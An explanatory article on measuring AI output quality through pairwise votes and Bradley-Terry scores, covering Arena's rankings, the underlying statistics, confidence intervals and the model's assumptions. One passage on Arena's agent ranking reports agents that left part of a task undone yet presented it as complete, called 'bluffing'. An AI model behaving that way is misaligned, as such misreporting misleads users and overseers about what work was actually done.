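# Pairwise preference judgments and Bradley-Terry scores as measures of the quality of AI outputs, and what they miss about performance in use

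## Why AI outputs are judged in pairs

Pairwise comparison is a common way to measure the quality of AI outputs. A rater (a member of the public, a hired annotator, an expert or another AI model) sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical procedure from 1952, then turns thousands or millions of these votes into one score per system. Public rankings of chatbots, image generators and speech systems use these scores, and AI companies test unreleased models on the largest of these rankings before deciding which version to release.

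On the website Arena, a user might ask for a short speech to give at a colleague's retirement party. Two answers appear side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them. One is warm and runs to five paragraphs; the other is brief and includes a joke. The user votes for the brief one, and the site then reveals which model wrote each. No one scores the speeches individually, and there is no correct speech to check them against.

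### Outputs without an answer key

Multiple-choice exams have answer keys, and some programming exercises come with tests that serve the same purpose, but most of what people ask of a chatbot has neither. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the website's method, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. They also objected that the questions in ordinary benchmarks, the fixed tests on which developers usually compare models, can end up in training data, which makes the results much less meaningful. Only the missing answer key is a reason to hold a vote, because new questions can address the training-data problem. Weekly programming contests, an example Chiang and colleagues give, supply new problems and still mark every solution right or wrong.

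NVIDIA gives users of its comparison tool much the same advice, which is to have people compare outputs when there is no ground truth and to use an automatic metric when there is one. Many outputs have a ground truth only in part, such as a market report whose growth figures are right or wrong but whose style is a matter of taste.

The usual reason for asking people to compare two outputs, instead of giving each a mark out of ten, is that people use marks differently. Suppose a strict rater would give system X's answer a 5 and system Y's a 4, while a generous rater would give the same answers 9 and 8. Both think X is better. But if the strict rater sees only X's answer and the generous rater sees only Y's, Y scores higher, 8 to 5. A comparison avoids this problem because each rater applies the same strictness to both answers.

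Chiang and colleagues chose pairs because they thought it would be difficult to hold a large crowd of users to one grading rubric. Speech researchers make a similar case against the mean opinion score, an average of listeners' absolute ratings that has long been a standard test in their field. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that such ratings depend on how each listener calibrates the scale. Neither group tested the claim by having the same raters both score outputs and compare them in pairs. Preferring pairs is a plausible rule of thumb, but the case for it is probably weakest when trained raters share a detailed rubric.

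Pairwise votes are steadier, but they record only which output raters think is better, not how good they think either one is. In the example above, the strict rater thought both answers were mediocre and the generous rater thought both were excellent, yet they voted the same way.

### From handwriting to chatbots

The method goes back to 1927, when the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment", a model for turning comparisons into a scale. People compare objects, such as weights or samples of handwriting, two at a time. Two weights feel farther apart if people call one heavier 95 times in 100 than if they do so 60 times in 100. Given enough of these proportions, the model can place all the objects on a line.

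The line represents how heavy the objects feel. Anybody can compare the result with a reading from a pair of scales, but no such reading exists for handwriting or for the statements about capital punishment that Thurstone soon had people compare to measure attitudes.

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for set theory, developed a closely related model in 1929 to rate chess players in tournaments, even if they had not all met equally often. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952 for taste tests, and it now carries their names.

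The same arithmetic can be used to rate chess players and the samples in a taste test. Chatbot rankings took their vocabulary from chess, including battles, leaderboards and Elo points, which are named after the rating system for chess players. But the votes are much more like a taste test, because each one records which output a person preferred, whereas the rules of chess determine the winner whatever the spectators think.

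AI companies were already privately collecting comparisons to train chatbots when a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a public voting site in April 2023.

### Arena

The site began as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and in January 2026 dropped "LM" (language model) from its name because it had expanded beyond text. Visitors type whatever they like, and two models answer. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, users can send follow-up requests to the same two models before voting, and the site draws new models after a vote.

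In the set of 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, users could vote for one model, the other, a tie, or "both bad". Only "both bad" lets a user say that neither answer was acceptable, so it is the only option that involves a standard outside the pair. NVIDIA's tool lets annotators say whether they prefer an output strongly or mildly, and the listeners in Anand and colleagues' study could also answer "both good".

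Names stay hidden because a user who knows that an answer came from a famous model may judge the name rather than the answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that users cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the official rankings, and neither do votes in a separate mode where users choose the two models. A conversation can also reveal which model is answering, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out exchanges that mentioned a model or a company by name.

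Votes are harder to interpret when a user continues the conversation after an earlier vote, because both new models receive the earlier winning answer and may be continuing from text that neither wrote. LMArena found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, while the longest session had 118 votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rankings therefore depend partly on which votes are counted.

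By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to Chiang and colleagues. In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months*. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some of those conversations were with a single model, so users had nothing to vote on. By October, Arena claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena makes its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include the companies whose models it ranks.

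Arena lists a new model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. On Arena's scale, a seven-point lead means raters would prefer the leader in about 51 of every 100 comparisons that produce a winner. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another. The news site cautioned that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability.

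### Beyond chat

The same format now covers most of what AI systems produce.

- **Speech:** Anand and colleagues collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, from over 1,900 native speakers.
- **Images:** Arena's *How It Works* lists separate rankings for generating images, editing them and making videos.
- **Translation:** The annual WMT evaluation campaign for machine translation ranked systems for years from annotators' judgments of which translation of a sentence was better.
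- **Files made by agents:** Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, compared agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with the help of tools, on 30 jobs that ended in documents, slides, data files or videos.

Li and colleagues used an AI judge as the rater. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. Because the judge could not open every kind of file, scripts first converted the agents' work into text and images.

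Unlike most voting sites, the speech study locked each listener's overall verdict and then had them compare the same two recordings on six specific qualities, including clear pronunciation, background noise and faithfulness to the written text. A listener could therefore prefer one recording overall and still report that it had skipped a word, which a plain vote can't record.

### Three questions in one vote

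Arena has described its votes in three ways. In its Battle Mode instructions, it tells users to vote for the response they prefer. In its general guide, it tells them to decide which answer best fits their needs. When it announced its new name, it presented the whole platform as a way to evaluate how AI performs in practice.

These are three different questions: which output people like more, which output better serves what the user meant, and which system fails less often in use. The differences hardly matter for the retirement speech, since a speech that its speaker likes is more or less a speech that works, but they do matter for a spreadsheet.

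Suppose a freelance designer needs the year's total business expenses for a tax return. The designer uploads a folder of receipts and asks for a spreadsheet with one row per month and a total at the bottom. Two AI systems each produce one. Sheet A has coloured headings, tidy currency formatting and a small chart, while sheet B is a bare grid. Both list the months in rows 2 to 13. Sheet A's formula adds only rows 2 to 12, so its total leaves out December, while sheet B's total is correct.

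Most people who glance at the two files will like sheet A more, and for a brochure or a birthday card, that might be what matters. If the designer votes after only a glance, sheet A will win the comparison.

But the designer wanted a number that could go on a tax form, and only sheet B has it. Which sheet is better depends on what the person wants as well as on what the file contains. If the designer had typed the same words but mainly wanted a layout to copy, sheet A could have been the better answer despite its wrong total. An outsider who votes on the pair has to guess the purpose, and even the designer, who knows it, still has to notice the mistake.

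This pair of files can't show how often each system gets a formula wrong. The system behind sheet A might make an error in one spreadsheet out of 200, and the system behind sheet B in one out of ten. To find out, someone has to check the formulas in a large number of spreadsheets from each system and count the failures. They can do this for one system without involving a second.

More careful voting helps with part of this. If the designer clicks on the total, finds the mistake and votes for sheet B, the vote agrees with what the designer meant, but it is still one comparison on one job. If both sheets had left out December, only a "both bad" vote would have left a sign of the error in the data, and the designer might well have picked A for its looks instead.

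Checking also takes more work than choosing. A user sees the colours at once but has to click a cell to see its formula. An AI judge that receives only a picture of the spreadsheet can see the total but has no way to see the formula that produced it.

Arena itself uses no pairwise comparisons in its agent ranking, which appeared in 2026. The first version relied instead on signals from individual sessions, such as whether the user marked the task as a success and whether the agent tried to call a tool that does not exist. In those sessions, Arena's researchers found agents that left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which they named "bluffing". A user who chooses between two files by their appearance is unlikely to notice this.

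## How votes become a Bradley-Terry score

Arena's text ranking, unlike its agent ranking, is based on pairwise votes, more than nine million of them. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes to give each system a score, such as 1527. Fitting the model means finding the set of scores under which the votes people cast would have been most probable.

### The formula

Give every system i a score θᵢ. Under the model, the chance that system i beats system j depends only on the gap between their scores:

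P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, so the formula shortens to σ(θᵢ − θⱼ). When the two scores are equal, i has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73% and a lead of 2 to 88%, but no finite lead raises it to 100%.

The same model has another form that is often easier to think with. Newman (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, follows Zermelo in giving each system a positive strength, πᵢ = exp(θᵢ). (The letter π is only a label here, not the number.) The formula then becomes

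P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A system of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at odds of 3 to 2, then A must beat C at odds of 9 to 4, or 69.2% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Arena relies on this to put 427 models on one scale, because many older models were no longer on the site when newer ones were added.

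The likelihood of a set of scores is the product, over all the votes, of the probability that the formula gives to the way each vote went. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times that i beat j, then

log L(θ) = Σ wᵢⱼ · log P(i beats j)

with the sum running over every ordered pair of systems. The best-fitting scores are the ones that make this sum as large as possible. The simplest way to include a tie is to count it as half a win for each side.

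### Three systems and 300 votes

Suppose raters compare systems A, B and C, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 70 times. Bradley-Terry scores can only approximate these three results together, because scores that match the first two exactly imply that A beats C 69.2% of the time, rather than 70%.

At the maximum of the likelihood, the number of wins that the model predicts for each system equals the number it actually had. That condition is enough to solve the example. Set B's score at 0. A did as well against B as B did against C, so A must sit as far above B as C sits below it. Call that distance x. A won 130 of its 200 comparisons, so 100σ(x) + 100σ(2x) = 130, or

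σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.3

There is no simple formula for x, but it can be found quickly by trial and error. The left side is 1.289 at x = 0.40 and 1.302 at x = 0.42. The solution is about 0.417.

Elo scores are the same scores on a different scale. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of θ is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 173.7 points. That puts A at about +72, B at 0 and C at about −72.

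The fitted scores give A a 60.3% chance of beating B, B the same chance of beating C, and A a 69.7% chance of beating C. In the actual votes, raters chose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. With only 100 votes per pair, luck would typically move each of those percentages by about five points, so a misfit of 0.3 points is no reason to doubt the model here.

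### Finding the scores by computer

Trial and error is impractical with hundreds of systems, but the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so any statistics package can fit it. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) sets up the regression as a table with a row for each vote and a column for each system. In each row, the system shown as "model A" gets −1, the system shown as "model B" gets +1, and all the others get 0. The regression predicts whether B won, and the coefficient it produces for each column is that system's score.

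A regression of this kind minimises a penalty called cross-entropy, the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the model gives a system a 70% chance and that system wins, the vote adds 0.36 to the penalty. If the system loses, which is an upset, the vote adds 1.20. The regression minimises the total by adjusting the scores until the model predicts upsets about as often as they occur.

The regression form also lets analysts add columns for factors other than the systems being compared. Arena does this to adjust for style. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two more columns in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. In those votes, one column adjusts for the advantage of the model on the left, and the other adjusts for the advantage of a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier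 part of the chat.

Zermelo solved the problem in 1929 without a regression package. His method starts from any positive strengths, such as 1 for everyone, and then updates each system in turn:

new πᵢ = (total wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. Repeating the updates leads to the best-fitting strengths, but slowly. Newman rearranged the same equation into a different update:

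new πᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

In the example above, if A, B and C all start at strength 1 and each is updated once, in that order, Zermelo's rule puts A about 93 Elo points above C, while Newman's puts it about 135 points above. The final gap is 145 points.

Newman's version was over a hundred times faster on some of his data sets. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extended the approach to contests with more than two competitors, where it needed 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than Zermelo's rule, depending on the data. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) also favoured Newman's variant. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so every correct method reaches the same scores and ranking, and the choice between them affects only the computing time.

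### When no finite answer exists

Sometimes no set of finite scores fits the votes best. Suppose a new system has won all 20 of its comparisons. Raising its score always makes that record more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite. The same problem arises when every member of a group of systems has won every comparison against outsiders, because widening the gap between the group's scores and the outsiders' scores always improves the fit.

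A chain of comparisons also has to link every system to every other. If raters compared A only with B and C only with D, the votes would determine the difference in scores within each pair, but not between the pairs.

Together, these requirements mean that however we divide the systems into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Mathematicians call such a voting record strongly connected, and Zermelo proved that it has exactly one best set of scores once the scale's starting point is fixed.

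One remedy, which Newman describes, is to add two imaginary games to every system's record, a win and a loss against an average opponent. If the new system's 20 wins all came against average opponents, its record becomes 21 wins and one loss, which puts it about 529 points above average instead of infinitely far. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a related remedy, a penalty on large scores. Both remedies make the score finite, but a score like 529 depends heavily on the imaginary loss. This problem rarely arises in Arena's text ranking, where nearly all the models have thousands of votes. It could easily arise in a study with 30 tasks per pair, such as the comparison of agents by Li and colleagues.

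### Only the gaps count

Adding 500 points to every score in a ranking doesn't change any predicted win chance, because each chance depends only on the difference between the scores of two systems i and j, and (θᵢ + 500) − (θⱼ + 500) = θᵢ − θⱼ. The new scores fit the votes exactly as well as the old ones, so no number of votes could show which set is right.

Whoever publishes a ranking therefore has to choose where the scale starts. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score at 0, as the example did with B. Newman makes the average strength 1 (the geometric mean, to be exact), so that each system's strength is its odds of beating an average competitor. To make their figures look like chess ratings, Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply by 400 and add 1000, a change that they call purely cosmetic. (The factor of 400 applies to scores in powers of ten; for the natural-logarithm scores in the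 formula above, the factor is 173.7.)

A score of 1527 on its own thus has no meaning as a level of quality, and it can't be turned into an error rate. A gap does have a meaning, because it converts into a chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026, which covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, the gaps convert as follows.

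| Lead in Elo points | Expected wins per 100 comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (7th) over Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) |
| 15 | 52.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over Gemini 4 Neon (3rd) |
| 26 | 53.7 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) |
| 100 | 64.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over a model with 1427 points |
| 222 | 78.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over Granite 4.1 8B (1305 points) |

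These figures count a tie as half a win, and where a ranking adjusts for style, they apply to two answers of similar style. Even the top-ranked model should lose to the tenth-ranked in about 46 comparisons out of 100. A model with a 100-point lead should still lose more than a third of comparisons, and on Arena a 100-point range covers roughly the top 120 models. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, should beat the leader more than one time in five.

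### Elo updates and win rates

People often call Arena's numbers Elo ratings, but since December 2023 that has been true only of the units. Arena originally used the updating rule from chess, which changes a rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose K is 32 and two systems both start at 1000. X wins the first comparison, which moves X to 1016 and Y to 984. Then Y wins the second. Because the ratings now favour X, Y gains more than 16 points and finishes about 3 points ahead. If Y had won first and X second, X would have finished ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit rates them as equal in both cases, because only the win totals enter the likelihood.

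Ratings that depend on the order of games make sense for chess players, whose skill changes, because recent games are better evidence of how they play now. For a fixed set of models, the effect of vote order is mostly noise. Chiang and colleagues had tried to control it by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and calculating ratings for each. The scores were stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide. After the switch to Bradley-Terry, the scores hardly moved and the intervals became narrower.

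A Bradley-Terry fit assumes that each system stays the same, so when Chiang and colleagues switched to it, they stopped pooling the votes for two releases of GPT-4 under one name. The March 2023 release scored 1201 and the June release 1152, so a pooled score would have described neither. With that gap, the March release would be expected to win 57% of comparisons with the June release. They were cautious about what caused the gap, because the site's users might have changed in the meantime and the older release had never been compared with the newest competitors.

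A raw win rate is simpler than either method, and it ranks systems in the same order as Bradley-Terry scores when every pair has been compared equally often, as in the three-system example. The orders can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose A has been compared only with B, and won 60 of 100 comparisons. B won the other 40, plus 630 of 900 comparisons with a weaker system, D. B's win rate is 67% and A's is 60%, so a ranking by win rate puts B first, although A beat B more often than it lost. The Bradley-Terry model puts A about 70 points above B and B about 147 above D. It also predicts that A would beat D 78% of the time, although A and D were never compared.

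### Which votes count, and for how much

Arena discards some votes before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. In July 2025, according to Arena, capping votes on the most repeated prompts removed about 10% of all votes, and filtering out prompts that tried to make a model reveal its identity removed just under 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

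Chiang and colleagues tested an early detector of this kind, which compares each user's votes with other people's votes on the same pair of models and looks for an accumulation of unusual choices. The test included 25 users picked by hand as suspicious because their prompts were meaningless or repetitive, and 25 ordinary users. At a strict setting, the detector flagged 13 of the suspicious users and 1 ordinary user. At a looser setting, it flagged 21 suspicious users and 8 ordinary ones. The test was small, but it suggests that any filter that avoids flagging most honest voters will also miss some junk votes.

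The remaining votes are spread very unevenly across pairs of models. Among twelve models that Chiang and colleagues tabulated, one pair had 3,053 votes and another had 30. This is partly deliberate, because their rule for pairing models favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate pairwise win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate Bradley-Terry scores.

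Uneven sampling would do little harm if the model were exactly right, because every pair would imply the same scores. When the model is only approximately right, the fitted scores depend most on the pairs that raters see most often. In the three-system example, suppose raters had compared A with C 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 70%. The estimated gap between A and C would grow from 145 points to 147. On Arena, a two-point change can move a system three places.

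To counter this, Chiang and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair, so the result estimates what the scores would be if every pair were equally common. Arena introduced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025, particularly to handle new and retired models. The weighting makes the scores less precise, because a vote on a rare pair counts heavily and any chance variation in it is magnified. Arena's confidence intervals widened as a result.

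### How certain a score is

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed with another set of voters and requests. Arena used to estimate this with a bootstrap, in which it drew many new sets of votes at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and refit the model to each set to see how much the scores varied. Since July 2025, it has calculated the intervals directly from a formula. Arena found that the two methods agreed closely. The company, then called LMArena, later published its ranking code, which runs more than 30 times faster than the old version, partly because it skips the bootstrap.

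The formula is a sandwich estimator. An ordinary standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. The faster the fit worsens as a score moves away from its estimate, the smaller that score's standard error. This calculation is correct only if the model is correct. A sandwich estimator also measures how strongly the individual votes pull the scores in different directions. It gets its name from placing that measurement between two copies of the inverse curvature. If the model is correct, the extra terms cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

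Chiang and colleagues preferred the sandwich method for confidence intervals to a bootstrap because it gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples. With enough votes, its intervals also remain valid when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but they then cover the best-fitting scores, which are not quite the same as the true chances of one model beating another. In the simulations, the intervals contained the right scores about as often as they should. Because the simulated votes came from a Bradley-Terry model, this is a good check on the arithmetic but doesn't test how well real votes follow the formula.

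For a system that wins about half its comparisons against opponents whose scores are already well known, the 95% interval on its score is roughly ±680 divided by the square root of its number of votes. This rule fits an undated Arena table, apparently from shortly before 22 November, fairly well. The first-place model, from Google, had 4,273 votes and a score of 1526 ± 10, and the rule gives ±10.4. The second-place model, also from Google, had 20,779 votes and a score of 1522 ± 5, and the rule gives ±4.7.

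The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Establishing a 15-point lead from direct comparisons between two models takes roughly 2,000 votes, and establishing a two-point lead takes about 116,000, which few pairs of models will ever get. Extra votes also don't correct for a taste that most voters share, because they only measure it more precisely.

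### Raw rank and rank spread

Intervals this wide make an ordinary numbered list misleading. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues gave each model the best rank that its interval allowed, so several models could share first place. In November 2025, Arena replaced this with two figures. The raw rank is simply the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best position to the worst that the confidence intervals allow:

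- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

In the table with the two Google models at the top, the leader's interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay entirely above that, so the leader's best rank was 1. Two other models had intervals reaching above 1516, so its worst rank was 3. The third-place model, from Meta, scored 1511 ± 6 and had a rank spread of 1 to 8. Under the older rule, all three would have shared first place.

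Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a cautious test. The intervals of the first and third models overlapped by about one point, from 1516 to 1517. But for the two models to be equal, both scores would have to be off by nearly their full margins in opposite directions, which is less likely than either error alone. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap between the models runs from about 3 to 27 points and excludes zero. For a choice between two particular models, the interval for the gap is a better guide than whether the spreads overlap.

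Rank spreads are widest in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. A model in 109th place, with 4,004 votes and a score of 1434 ± 10, had a spread of 84 to 137.

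## What a single score assumes

Confidence intervals and rank spreads account for chance in which votes were collected, but not for the possibility that one number is the wrong way to describe a system. A single score makes sense only if the systems fall into a consistent order, that order is much the same for every rater and every kind of request, and nobody has picked the published results from a larger set. None of these assumptions is exactly true of chatbots, but some of the violations matter much more than others.

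### Consistent ordering

Suppose system A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. Each system has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by ten percentage points each time. Collecting more votes would narrow the confidence intervals around 50% without correcting the error.

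Majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each rater is consistent. One rater might rank the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The cycle violates a property called stochastic transitivity. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the strong form, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A weaker form requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than both, because it fixes exactly how often A should beat C by multiplying the odds that A beats B by the odds that B beats C.

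Votes can violate the strong form without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70 times in 100 and B beats C 70 times in 100, but A beats C only 60 times in 100. A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70. These totals match the three-system example in the previous section, so the scores are again about +72, 0 and −72. The predictions in that example were within 0.3 percentage points of the votes, but here they miss by almost ten on every pair. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart.

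A goodness-of-fit test can show whether a record departs from the Bradley-Terry model by more than chance would explain. For each pair, the test squares the difference between actual and predicted wins and divides it by the variance expected from chance, then adds up the results. With three systems, chance alone produces a total above 3.8 about one time in 20. The earlier example gives 0.01. The cycle and the 70-70-60 record both give about 12, which is strong evidence against the model.

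Ameli and colleagues analysed 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, covering 3,455 different pairs. Alongside the ordinary model, they fitted a more flexible one that lets some pairs be less predictable than others with the same gap in scores, so it can break the strong form of transitivity. The typical error in the number of wins for a pair, weighted towards pairs with many votes, fell from about 30 with the ordinary model to about 17 with the flexible one. Some of that improvement comes from having five times as many adjustable numbers, but it suggests that one number per chatbot leaves something out.

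The practical effect looks small, though. The average penalty per vote (the cross-entropy from the previous section) fell only from 0.6554 to 0.6549. When Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 12 models, the top places were stable and the lower ones moved around more. Neither of the two versions can represent a true cycle, so comparing them can't show how often cycles occur. Anyone choosing between two systems can avoid the problem by looking at the direct votes between them, if there are enough.

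### One kind of rater

Suppose half of all raters like brief answers and choose A over B 80% of the time, while the other half like detail and choose B over A 80% of the time. A and B split the total vote evenly, so they get the same score, even though each group clearly prefers one of them. If each group had its own ranking, A would lead by 241 Elo points among raters who like brevity and trail by the same margin among those who like detail.

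If the people who like brevity make up 60% of raters, A wins 56% of comparisons and leads by 42 points, which doesn't describe either group's preferences. The lead would also change if the site attracted a different mix of raters, even if both systems and everybody's tastes stayed the same.

The obvious test is to fit the model separately to each group and see whether the scores differ by more than their confidence intervals allow. This requires knowing something about the raters. Without that, statisticians often model differences between raters as differences in reliability. A simple version gives each rater r a reliability qᵣ between 0 and 1:

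P(r prefers i to j) = qᵣ · σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − qᵣ) · ½

A rater with qᵣ = 1 votes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and a rater with qᵣ = 0 chooses at random. The fit estimates the reliabilities and the scores together, largely from how well each rater's votes agree with everyone else's.

A reliability model is a good remedy for careless voting. If a fifth of votes are cast at random, a system that careful raters prefer 70% of the time wins only 66% of the time, and its lead shrinks from 147 points to 115. The model can restore the lost points.

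Estimating each rater's reliability can make the scores worse when raters have real differences in taste. With enough votes from each person in the 60/40 example, the best fit gives the people who like detail a reliability of zero. It then puts A 241 points ahead, as if 40% of the raters had no opinion. Arena's filter for arbitrary-looking votes may have a similar problem if it treats unusual choices as careless. Where tastes differ, publishing a score for each group is better.

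### One kind of request

A system can be good at code and poor at poems, but an overall score averages over whatever people happened to ask. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from spring and summer 2025, about 26% of requests involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, with some requests falling into more than one category.

Suppose system X wins 70% of its comparisons with system Y on coding requests and 40% on everything else. If 26% of requests are about code, X wins 47.8% overall and scores 15 points below Y. If coding rises to 40% of requests and neither system changes, X wins 52% and scores 14 points above Y.

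The mix of languages on Arena changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, found that the share of requests in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, around the time Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

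A changing mix of tasks matters more because sites retire old models, which then stop receiving votes. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Most early comparisons used the first task, and most later ones used the second. When D dropped out halfway, the final ranking differed from the one produced when D stayed in, with A and D too low and B and C too high.

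The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not whether or how much it has distorted Arena's. But retirement was common. Of 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked, 205 had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's code officially listed 47 as retired. According to its current rules, Arena now publicly lists every model it retires from battles.

Rankings by category are the usual remedy, and Arena publishes many of them. But a ranking that uses only the 12% of votes on creative writing has confidence intervals about three times as wide as one that uses all votes. Arena also relies on a language model to sort the requests, and it makes mistakes. In LMArena's own test, which used labels from four other language models as the answer key, the model it adopted found only about 70% of the requests that belonged under "instruction following". The category's share of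 requests fell sharply, largely because Arena switched to this stricter model, so the fall is little evidence of what users wanted.

Scores from different category rankings are not comparable either, as IT之家 warned in its report on Arena's rankings for the first week of September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505 in the general text ranking and 1552 in the coding ranking, but each ranking has its own starting point, so the higher score does not mean the model was better at coding.

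### Ties

The original Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, but raters often choose them. Ameli and colleagues found that 20.4% of the votes they analysed were ties. In conference slides on the same work, Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) put the share at over a third. The slides do not explain the larger figure, but it may include "both bad" votes, which do not mean that two answers are equally good.

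Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena has done, discards information. If A beats B 60 times and loses 40 times, it gets the same 70-point lead as if it had won 20 times, tied 80 times and never lost, because both records count as 60 wins out of 100. But a user who picks A will often get the worse output under the first record and almost never under the second. Dropping the ties is no better, since a record of 20 wins and no losses has no finite best-fitting score.

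Two models from the statistics literature give ties a probability of their own. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater who cannot see a big enough difference between two outputs calls a tie. With strengths πᵢ and πⱼ and a threshold parameter ν of at least 1,

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ)

and whatever probability is left after both sides' chances of winning goes to a tie. When ν is 1, there are no ties and the formula is Bradley-Terry again.

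Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a term for ties to the denominator instead:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Here ν can be any positive number, and a larger ν means more ties. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

If two equal systems tie 20% of the time, ν is 1.5 in Rao and Kupper's model and 0.5 in Davidson's. With these values, when one system is three times as strong as the other, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that the stronger one wins 67% of the time, ties 15% and loses 18%. Davidson's predicts about 62%, 18% and 21%. Davidson's model keeps the odds of winning to losing at exactly 3 to 1, as in Bradley-Terry, whereas Rao and Kupper's raises them to about 3.7 to 1.

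Ameli and colleagues found that neither model fitted the Arena data well with a single ν for all pairs, with errors of more than 10% on ties. When they let ν vary with the systems being compared, the typical error in Rao and Kupper's model fell from about 104 ties per pair to about 17, but the number of adjustable parameters rose from 130 to 2,709.

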